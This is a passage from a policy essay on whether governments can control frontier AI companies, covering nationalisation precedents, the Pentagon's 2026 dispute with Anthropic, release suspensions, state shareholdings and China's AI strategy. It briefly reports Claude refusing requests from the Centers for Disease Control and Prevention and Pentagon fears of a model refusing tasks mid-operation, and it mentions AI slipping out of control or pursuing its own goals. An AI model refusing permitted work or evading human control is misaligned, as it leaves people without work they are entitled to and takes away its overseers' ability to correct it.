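Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late, as it had with the atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials formed a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. The full programme began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner thought that a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, might similarly change the government's mind.

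Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, by May 2026, the companies hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided the trillions and the government hadn't invoked the Defense Production Act for such a project. A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum therefore lists the prediction as open, but finds that investment has exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections. Private investors have so far paid for a build-out on a scale that he thought would eventually need funding from Congress.

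Something like his frightening demonstration may already have happened. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. The government responded with a voluntary 30-day review of new models and, later, a brief ban on two of them. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but no new law had passed by early December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

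Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed, and his prediction is loose. He wrote that the project might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so a few large defence contracts could be enough to prove him right. The merger and the secure site are better tests because they would change how companies develop AI.

### From contracts to full nationalisation

A government can also gain some control over AGI without owning the companies.

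| Arrangement | What the state gains | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Use of the company's models on agreed terms | Its other business, and the right to refuse work |
| Security clearances | Vetted staff who can work with secret information | Its choice of research and products |
| Shared secure facilities | Better protection for certain models, and a close view of them | Ownership, and whatever it develops elsewhere |
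| Soft nationalisation | A say over training, release, customers or staff | Ownership and most of its profits |
| Full nationalisation | Ownership and direct command | Nothing, though its owners may receive compensation |

Contracts are the easiest to arrange but give the state the least control, as the Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic. Security clearances let company staff work more closely with the state. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to help with cyber operations against China. Clearances also let officials give a company secret warnings about spies. In a shared facility, the state could guard a dangerous model itself, but it would learn little about models the company trained elsewhere.

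*Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, predicts that the American government will gradually increase its control over AI companies as its security concerns grow. The essay describes 13 sets of measures that the government could combine to suit a particular threat, including limits on large training runs, checks on customers, control over which research a company may publish, and rules about whom it may employ. An article in the Cairo Review similarly predicts that the state would first demand information, then require permission for certain training runs or releases, and then integrate companies into secret work, with priority access to chips and power. It argues that soft nationalisation has already begun.

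This movement can also reverse. The Cairo Review's first example is a Biden administration order that required developers to report their safety tests, but Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

Full nationalisation would be much harder. The government can restrict exports or block foreign transactions without asking Congress, but it would need Congress's approval to take over a company, according to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. It would also have to compensate the owners. Google's AI work is closely tied to the rest of its business, so the state could hardly take over the AI work without damaging the rest.

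A reader who commented on *Soft Nationalization* doubted that these legal and economic obstacles would stop a frightened government. He argued that officials would find a way around them if they came to believe that superintelligence would decide the country's future. One of the essay's writers replied that ownership and control are different. A government that could already decide who used a model and when a company released it might gain little from owning the company.

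### Two precedents: atomic energy and space launch

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on a strategic technology. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took ownership of the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produced it. The law barred patents on nuclear weapons and made information about them secret by default. Companies still did much of the work, but as contractors. General Electric, for example, ran the government's plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington.

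The US government's monopoly on nuclear technology kept the bomb under public control, but it also had drawbacks. Private companies couldn't own nuclear reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission then had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, largely because these jobs conflicted. A state AGI project could have the same problem if the agency in charge of winning the race also judged whether its system was safe.

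Space launch shifted from government toward private companies. NASA owned the Space Shuttle, which it retired in 2011. From 2006 it paid companies fixed sums to develop their own spacecraft, and then bought flights from them. The companies invested some of their own money and could sell launches to other customers.

NASA hired both SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts, and SpaceX first did so in 2020. Boeing's capsule had so many problems on its 2024 test flight that NASA brought the two astronauts home with SpaceX. This supports the argument for several teams, since a programme that relied on Boeing alone would have been in serious trouble. But Boeing's problems also left NASA dependent on SpaceX. In June 2025, during a quarrel with Trump, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, threatened to retire the company's capsule, then withdrew the threat within hours.

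When NASA turned to commercial launch, a success that advocates of private AGI can cite, it had advantages that a government overseeing AI lacks. It had flown astronauts for decades, so it knew what to ask for and how to check the result. Segal notes that the leading AI companies understand the technology better than their regulators do. NASA was also by far the most important customer for flights with astronauts, while AI companies can earn most of their money from customers other than the government. A failure to control AGI could also endanger everyone, not just the crew of one launch.

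The atomic precedent also fits AGI poorly, because by 1946 the government already owned the bomb and the factories that made it. Congress only had to keep private companies out of a field they had barely entered. To create the same monopoly over AGI, it would have to take a working industry from its shareholders. That industry is becoming more valuable and more important to the rest of the economy, so a government that expects to want a monopoly eventually will find it harder to create one the longer it waits.

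### The dispute over nationalisation

Supporters of nationalisation come from different political camps. Aschenbrenner describes himself as a believer in the private sector who changed his mind after joining an AI company. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the public can't leave to "oligarchs". By his account, Anthropic wants regulators to block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He has a point that a company shouldn't choose that threshold for everyone else.

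Adam Thierer gives the free-market case against nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that markets find out by letting companies try them and fail. Under state ownership, officials would have to decide which companies deserved support and which methods and uses to develop. He expects this to slow innovation, weaken the country against its competitors and threaten free speech. He also objects to "soft" nationalisation, by which he means government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. (*Soft Nationalization* uses the term more broadly, for many kinds of growing control.)

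Thierer's argument is convincing for commercial products, where a failed experiment mostly hurts the company that tried it, but less so for a technology whose failure could harm millions of people who never agreed to take part. He also prefers general regulations and broad taxes to state ownership, so his argument doesn't require a government to leave companies entirely alone.

Company leaders have made nationalisation easier to defend by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The Cairo Review points out that the comparison gives governments a reason to control AI as they control those weapons. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, rejects the comparison, saying that he recommends his chips to his family but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

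The most serious objection to nationalisation is that it could concentrate power. A government that owned the only AGI could use it to watch its critics, influence elections or stay in office. Aschenbrenner replies that the American armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, but that laws and customs, such as generals refusing illegal orders, stop them.

But this protection lasts only while leaders need people to carry out their orders. Aschenbrenner warns that a company's chief executive could one day overthrow the government without help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same could be true of a president whose soldiers and officials were mostly machines. Private ownership doesn't remove the danger, since it may only change who holds the power. Several competing companies would at least divide that power, but they would also bring back the race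 that a state project was supposed to end.

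## Can a government keep authority over companies that build AGI?

A government can leave AGI to private companies for now and still plan to take charge later. The sovereignty argument's fourth premise is that this plan would work. For that, the government has to meet four conditions when the moment comes:

- It notices that a company is close to building something dangerous while there is still time to act.
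- It has the legal power to stop or direct the company.
- It has people with the skill to use that power well.
- It is willing to use the power, even at a high cost.

The plan fails if the government misses any one of the four conditions. If it has an 80% chance of meeting each, and the conditions are independent, it has only a 41% chance of meeting them all. They probably aren't independent, because a government with few experts is likely to notice late as well as act clumsily, but the calculation shows how quickly modest doubts about each condition add up.

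The best evidence on the premise comes from 2026, when the American government tried several times to overrule a leading AI company or its main chip supplier.

### What American law allows

The government has five main tools.

| Tool | What the government can do with it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Choose suppliers, set terms for them, and bar risky ones from its systems | A company can refuse the terms and sell to others |
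| Export controls | Require a licence before a company shares technology with foreigners | The company can still develop a model and use it at home |
| Defense Production Act | Put defence orders first, direct scarce supplies and demand information | Congress wrote it to get goods made, not to stop research |
| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | A purely American project may involve none |
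| Ownership | Share in profits, vote, or veto certain decisions | Control depends on the terms of the deal |

The Defense Production Act could help a government notice danger in time. The Cairo Review points out that the Act was the legal basis for the Biden-era reporting order, which also covered large computing clusters and which Trump revoked. A later president could probably issue a similar order without waiting for Congress. A president might also try to use the Act to send scarce chips or power equipment elsewhere. That would slow a developer down, but the company would almost certainly sue.

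Courts don't always defer to a president who cites an emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure.

These tools mostly affect a company's sales, supplies or shares. Congress has passed no law that lets officials halt a training run because it looks dangerous. It could pass one quickly if frightened enough, as it passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. But a law written that quickly would depend on officials already knowing what to ask for.

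### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could kill without human supervision. The company thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do for surveillance.

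According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions in its terms.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

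Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March but never used the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether the government can use that law to force a developer to remove its safety terms.

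The government still wanted the technology. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Dario Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, White House officials discussed working with the company, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. In August the California court ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this description, and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy. It also found that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

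The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system. In September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one that this phrase includes a supplier with no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that soldiers might die if Claude refused a task during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malice. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public campaigning.

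The case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

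Until then the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but the California court's injunction still blocks the wider ban. In the California case, the government's lawyers conceded that military contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the September ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon, and on contracts it was. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use a law aimed at compromised suppliers against any American company whose restrictions get in its way. But the Pentagon had asked for Claude without the two restrictions, and it didn't get that. Anthropic also kept developing AI and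 selling it to everyone else. It told the court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but that didn't deter investors when it went public in November.

The dispute also gives some reason to doubt the government's skill. In its four-page justification, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it can't access a model after handing it over. The appeals court relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with officials to fix the problem.

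Above all, the government used its power in this dispute to remove a company's restraint, while the sovereignty argument depends on the government being willing to restrain a company that is rushing. The dispute shows that Washington will punish a company it considers too cautious, which is weak evidence that it would punish a reckless one.

### Control over releases

The June suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is better evidence for the premise, because this time the government was more cautious than Anthropic, which complied.

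However, the government seems to have learned of the weakness in the models' safeguards only because a company told it. The Cairo Review cites reports that the warning came from Amazon's cloud business, which hosts Anthropic's models. Anthropic replied that the flaw was limited and that officials had given it no details. Much of the evidence is secret or disputed, so it is hard to say who was right. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision, and that nobody had clear authority to make it.

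Companies may do what the government wants without being ordered to. OpenAI reportedly delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives now believe that officials expect early access to advanced models and advance notice of major launches, although Trump's June order makes this voluntary. Companies have good reasons to comply, because they want government help with chips, electricity, permits and contracts. A company that believed it was a few weeks from AGI might care much less about that help.

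The government got its way both times, but only over the release of a product. A developer trains and tests a model, and can use it in its own research, before any customer sees it. Blocking the release protects the public from criminals who would misuse the model, but a spy could still steal it, the company could still lose control of it, and it could still help design its successor. A blocked release might even speed up research for a while, because the company could use the chips it had set aside for customers.

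A government's power to suspend sales also does not help against a developer that keeps its best model to itself, because there are no sales to suspend.

To control development, officials would have to know about a large training run before it began, test the model during training, and have the authority to stop the run. They would also need to monitor how the company used the model internally. Nuclear regulators work similarly, licensing a reactor before anyone builds it because it can melt down before it begins commercial operation.

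### Would owning part of the companies help?

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has bought stakes in American companies on an unusual scale. Counts differ because they cover different things. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count of companies by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, cites a Council on Foreign Relations count of 49 announced investments worth $30.8 billion. Earlier administrations also bought shares, but mostly in wars or crises and with approval from Congress, which this administration didn't seek.

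The deals below are a small selection. The last two are only proposals.

| Company | What the government has or might get | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, a chipmaker | About 10%, for up to $8.9 billion | Taken in August 2025 |
| U.S. Steel | A "golden share", with a veto over some decisions | Agreed in 2025 |
| GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker | About 2% | Agreement announced in 2026 |
| OpenAI | 5% | Reported offer by the company |
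| Nvidia, a chip designer | A stake of unknown size | An idea Trump has raised |

Trump also spoke in June 2026 about the public owning shares in leading AI companies, but Intel, U.S. Steel and GlobalFoundries don't train frontier models. He said in November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. CBS News cites a later report that he was still considering a stake.

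A shareholding doesn't necessarily bring control. The Intel deal gave the government no seat on the board, and the government agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Similarly, an ordinary 5% stake in OpenAI would bring the government 5% of any dividends but little say over research. The golden share in U.S. Steel is a better model for keeping authority over a company, because it carries a veto regardless of the size of the holding. A golden share in a frontier developer could let the government block the largest training runs.

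People disagree about whether owning shares in AI companies would make a government more willing to step in. The Cato Institute quotes Doug Farrar, a former Biden administration official, who thinks that stakes in the AI supply chain could give a future president leverage to regulate the industry. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, compares the government to a referee who has invested in one of the teams, and worries that it would favour companies in which it holds shares.

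DeHaven's worry seems more serious for AGI. If the government owned 5% of a company worth $1.3 trillion, its stake would be worth $65 billion, and an order that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost taxpayers $13 billion on paper. That is small relative to the federal budget, so it shouldn't determine whether the government issues the order, but the headlines would embarrass a president.

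### Trump's intervention at Nvidia

The government doesn't need shares to influence a company. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 11 November 2026. On 17 November its chairman said the directors didn't intend to bring him back, but on 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Between those two dates, Trump, Vice President JD Vance and two cabinet secretaries pressed the board to change its mind. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards, in remarks quoted in Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

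Nvidia confirmed part of this account. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* quotes the company's statement that the board heard from "senior levels" of the government and was confident that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. Osmonbekov reports that Trump said he also assured the directors that his administration wouldn't punish Nvidia for possible breaches of export controls or securities law if they rehired Huang. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, was investigating Nvidia at the time.

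The board may have had its own reasons for bringing Huang back. Nvidia's share price had fallen sharply, as Trump pointed out to the directors, and it rose 31% on the day the company announced Huang's return. It is therefore hard to know how much credit Trump deserves.

Even by Trump's own account, the government depended on the company as much as it commanded it. Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* reports that Trump had staked the country's economic growth on AI and feared that a Chinese company might hire Huang. If Trump did offer the assurance he described, then to keep the company strong he gave up some of his freedom to enforce the law, including the export controls that are supposed to keep advanced chips from China.

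Trump also held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia shares at the end of 2025, although the White House says outside firms manage his investments and that he has no influence over them.

### Do technology companies have a kind of sovereignty?

In his 2021 essay *The Technopolar Moment*, the political analyst Ian Bremmer argued that technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty. He pointed out that after the attack on the Capitol that January, Facebook and Twitter suspended the accounts of Donald Trump, then still president. The companies wrote the rules, judged that Trump had broken them and carried out the punishment. Governments can regulate such companies, but the companies design the digital world and run it from day to day.

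This argument is stronger for frontier AI. A developer decides who may use its model and which requests the model will refuse, and many of its users have no practical alternative. Hegseth similarly accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei denied this, saying that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Critics of Bremmer, including the political scientist Stephen Walt, usually reply that wealth doesn't replace coercive power. A company has no army or police force. Its staff and most of its data centres are on some state's territory, and that state can tax the company, arrest its executives or cut off its electricity. When Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, the company acted as a subject of the state rather than a rival sovereign, by suing in the government's own courts.

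History mostly supports this reply. In the early nineteenth century, the British East India Company ruled much of India with a private army larger than Britain's own. Parliament still abolished the company's rule in 1858, but only after a huge rebellion broke out in 1857. A state may therefore keep authority over a company but use it too late.

The reply is therefore convincing for companies in 2026, but less convincing for a company that has AGI. Such a company might be able to defend itself with cyberweapons, as Segal warns, or make itself so useful to officials that none of them would want to give the order. The fourth premise could therefore fail later even if Bremmer's claim is false today.

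### How authority could weaken without a conflict

A company can escape a government's control without defying it, because a government that depends on companies can become less willing to act against them. Trump's order against Anthropic gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using the company's products, because the armed forces couldn't switch them off immediately. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. He was right that competition protects a government from relying too much on any one company, but it doesn't help if the government needs to slow the whole industry.

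The Cairo Review expects dependence to have the opposite effect. It predicts that a state that relies on frontier models for cyber operations or targeting will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the company. This is plausible and fits the Pentagon's behaviour. But a guarantee that the army can use a model is different from the power to stop the company from building a more dangerous one. An army that relies on each new model might even oppose a pause in development.

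Secrecy makes danger harder for officials to notice, because they learn most of what they know about a new model from its developer. The review in Trump's June order takes place only before a release, so a company could use a model internally without ever facing it. The Cairo Review lists "loss of visibility", meaning a training run or leap in ability that officials discover too late, among the events that might push Washington towards taking direct control, but Washington can't react to such an event until officials discover it.

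The faster AI research moves, the harder it is for a government to keep authority over the companies doing it. If AI made research ten times faster, a company could make ten months of ordinary progress during a 30-day review, and the model under review might already be obsolete inside the company. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon had lasted almost nine months by the end of November 2026. At the same tenfold pace, a company could make more than seven years of ordinary progress in that time.

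A government can often act first and defend itself in court later, so lawsuits don't always delay it. The appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case, and described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk". But the California court blocked the other designation. A president who ordered a company to stop training might therefore succeed at once or be delayed in court for months, and nobody could know which beforehand.

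A government deciding when to regulate AGI companies faces a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can control it easily but has trouble knowing what controls it needs. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that controlling it has become slow and expensive.

The US government could reduce this problem without ending the race. It could require companies to report large training runs and internal use of their best models, hire enough experts to understand the reports, and ask Congress for the power to halt training under conditions set in advance. These steps would slow companies very little, yet the government still relies on voluntary arrangements. A government that is counting on stepping in later has good reason to take these steps now.

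## Do China and other states make the same choice?

The sovereignty argument's second premise is that a rival state will continue if ours stops. For the United States the rival is China, and the premise could mean three things. China might keep improving its AI whatever America does, which hardly anyone disputes. It might be trying to reach AGI before America. Or it might refuse to slow down even if America offered to slow down too. The last claim matters most, because a government has good reason to offer to slow down if its rival would do the same.

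### What China says it is building

The Chinese government's plans are mostly about using AI widely. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It sets no date for AGI. The English introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy*, an essay by a Chinese political economist, suggests that the leadership so far prefers practical uses of AI to the pursuit of superintelligence. (It also describes Xi Jinping's belief that AI can fix all the country's problems as "messianic", so a focus on adoption needn't mean modest hopes.)

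Several Chinese companies are more openly interested in AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Chinese interviewers in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Alibaba has publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence, according to *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), the research centre CSET's notice of an NBC News report. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

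He has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence. If he is right, they have less reason than their American competitors to fear losing control of AI or to think that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

Some Chinese AI researchers feel they are in a race. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his programming skills within a year. He wrote that slowing down would be pointless because other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. He also said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share AGI, and compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. His fear mirrors the American fear of Chinese AGI, though he was writing for himself and not for DeepSeek.

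Qian warns that outsiders often mistake China's AGI ambitions for achievements. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. She also doubts that China's surveillance gives its developers a large advantage in data. Chinese-language content makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and much of it is inside closed platforms such as WeChat, so Chinese and American companies train largely on the same Western internet.

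### How the state directs its developers

China has a compulsory licensing system for AI products. Before a company can offer the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion, it must file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the company submits a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms covering 31 kinds of risk. It must also show that its model answers sensitive questions acceptably without refusing too many ordinary ones. Companies have made over 6,000 filings, and a student start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba.

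Samm Sacks (2026), a fellow at the think tank New America, argues in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, an article for an Emirati newspaper, that the main purpose of China's AI regulation is censorship. She quotes China's minister of state security, who described AI as a tool of "cognitive warfare" against the country's political system. She adds that Chinese regulation goes well beyond speech. New rules on AI companions, meant to prevent self-harm, led some companies to withdraw their products, and in September the Supreme People's Court held that AI producers can be liable for injuries their systems cause.

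China is therefore stricter with its companies than the United States, where government review of new models is voluntary. But China's licence covers the launch of a service and, like the American review, does not cover a company's internal research.

The Communist Party also has influence inside companies. Its constitution requires a cell in any company with at least three Party members, and state-backed funds own 1% "golden shares" in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance. These arrangements give the Party a way to object to a project, though there is little public evidence that it has used them to change the pace of AI research.

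Frazier (2025) writes in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* that the Chinese government also supports AI through direct funding and preferential access to computing power. In January 2025, state investors set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). The fund equals about 1% of what four American technology companies plan to spend in 2026, so China's developers also depend heavily on private money.

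The Chinese government's handling of chips is the best evidence that reaching AGI quickly isn't its only priority. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that repeated technical failures delayed the model and led the company to return to Nvidia's. A month later the newspaper reported that the internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. If the government were in a hurry to reach AGI, it would have let these companies use the best chips they could get. It might well accept a delay to build up its own chip industry if it expected a long contest and feared that Washington would cut off its supply.

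Chinese officials seem at least as confident as American ones that they could take control later, which is the fourth premise of the sovereignty argument. Kuo writes in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* that if an AI went rogue, Beijing could respond by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. The premise is probably more likely to hold in China than in the United States, because courts in a one-party state are unlikely to block an order from the leadership.

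But Chinese companies often publish their models, which weakens the claim, because Beijing can't recall a model that people abroad have copied. About 70% of the derivative models on the sharing site Hugging Face are built on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

### Is China racing to AGI?

The case that China is racing rests mainly on its companies. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026), a report in the South China Morning Post, describes Chinese developers as trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. This evidence should worry Washington most, because a country that only wanted better factory robots would have less reason to pursue self-improvement.

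Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, makes the best case that China is running a different race. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, accepts that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement and trying to catch up with American models. But they have limited computing power and have progressed more slowly, so they think AI is still far from taking over its own development. Policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon.

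The first reading is mostly about companies and the second mostly about the state, so they conflict less than they appear to. Together they suggest that China's government wants AI adoption and independence from foreign chips, and lets its developers pursue AGI while they supply the models. This is also toleration, but unlike in the American case, the state closely controls what AI may say and do in public and makes no visible attempt to reach AGI by a certain date.

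Chan's reading could also become outdated. In June 2026, Premier Li Qiang warned of "losing control of technology" if governments regulated too slowly, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In September, a report linked to the internet regulator discussed a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, as Sacks notes. In November, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with its own goals that threatened human survival. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

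None of these texts called for slowing AI down, and a government that comes to expect an intelligence explosion might race harder. Americans who expect a rapid takeoff disagree about whether it is a reason to race or to slow down.

If Chan is broadly right, a short American slowdown probably wouldn't let China build AGI first. Chinese developers are behind and short of chips, and during a slowdown they would also have fewer new American models to imitate. A long slowdown would be riskier, since Chinese companies say they want to go further and their government has given them no reason to stop.

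### What outsiders can't observe

All of this comes from public statements and released models. Outsiders can't see what Xi's advisers tell him about AGI, whether the armed forces have a secret project, how capable the companies' unreleased models are, or how the companies divide their chips between research and customers. A large secret project would need many advanced chips, which are scarce in China, so it would be hard to run without noticeably slowing the commercial companies. Smuggled chips or a better algorithm would weaken this argument.

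Censorship makes public debate an imperfect guide. Liu broke off his discussion of a future communist society, saying he feared the censors wouldn't pass it, but his attack on American companies stayed online and received sympathetic coverage, including in a state-owned outlet. Chinese researchers may therefore find it easier to publish fears about Anthropic than fears about their own government's choices. It is also unclear whose view the *Qiushi* article represents, since some readers take it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy.

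Outsiders might not learn of an accident either. Kendra Schaefer, who researches technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a serious security incident could lead Beijing to tighten its control over published models. She expects Beijing not to share what happened, judging by its handling of COVID-19. An American government that feared a Chinese accident might therefore learn of one too late to help. It might also go on fearing an accident after one had already happened and made China more cautious.

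### Beijing's response to the pacing debate

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The Chinese government rejected the call, which was the closest thing yet to a public test of the second premise.

Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, gave the official reply on 14 September. He said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all countries to promote "open and inclusive" development. State newspapers were blunter. China Daily called Amodei's proposal a self-serving bid for profit. A Global Times editorial accused him of trying to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Mint's *AI development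 pace debate grows*.

The Global Times then extended the charge to his American opponents. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that the companies asking for a slowdown and the officials refusing one both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, argues that the country in front wants everyone else to slow down once its lead gets harder to keep, and predicts that no company will really slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the talk of runaway AI a cover story for companies whose huge investments haven't given them an overwhelming lead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance says three successive American administrations have treated China as their main competitor in AI.

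A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of Chinese expert opinion. But part of the charge is fair. In his essay, Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation. As Qian points out, Amodei limited any American slowdown to the size of the American lead, which he wanted to make as large as possible. From Beijing, this looks like a proposal for America to slow down a little and China to slow down more.

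The charge is less convincing as an account of what the companies believe. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that by December, Amodei and Altman both said they had slowed their internal development, and Altman said this had hurt OpenAI competitively. Those are the companies' own claims, but if they are true, Ma's prediction was wrong. A self-interested warning can also be correct, and *Qiushi* described much the same danger two months later, although it had no interest in protecting an American lead.

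Beijing's refusal shows that China won't slow down on Amodei's terms, but it is much weaker evidence that China would reject an equal bargain. China would have reason to be wary of an equal bargain too, because if both countries slowed by the same amount, China would stay in second place. Chan adds that Chinese leaders who think the danger is distant have little motive to make sacrifices now to avoid it. China might respond differently to an offer that eased chip controls in return for verified limits, but Amodei proposed the opposite.

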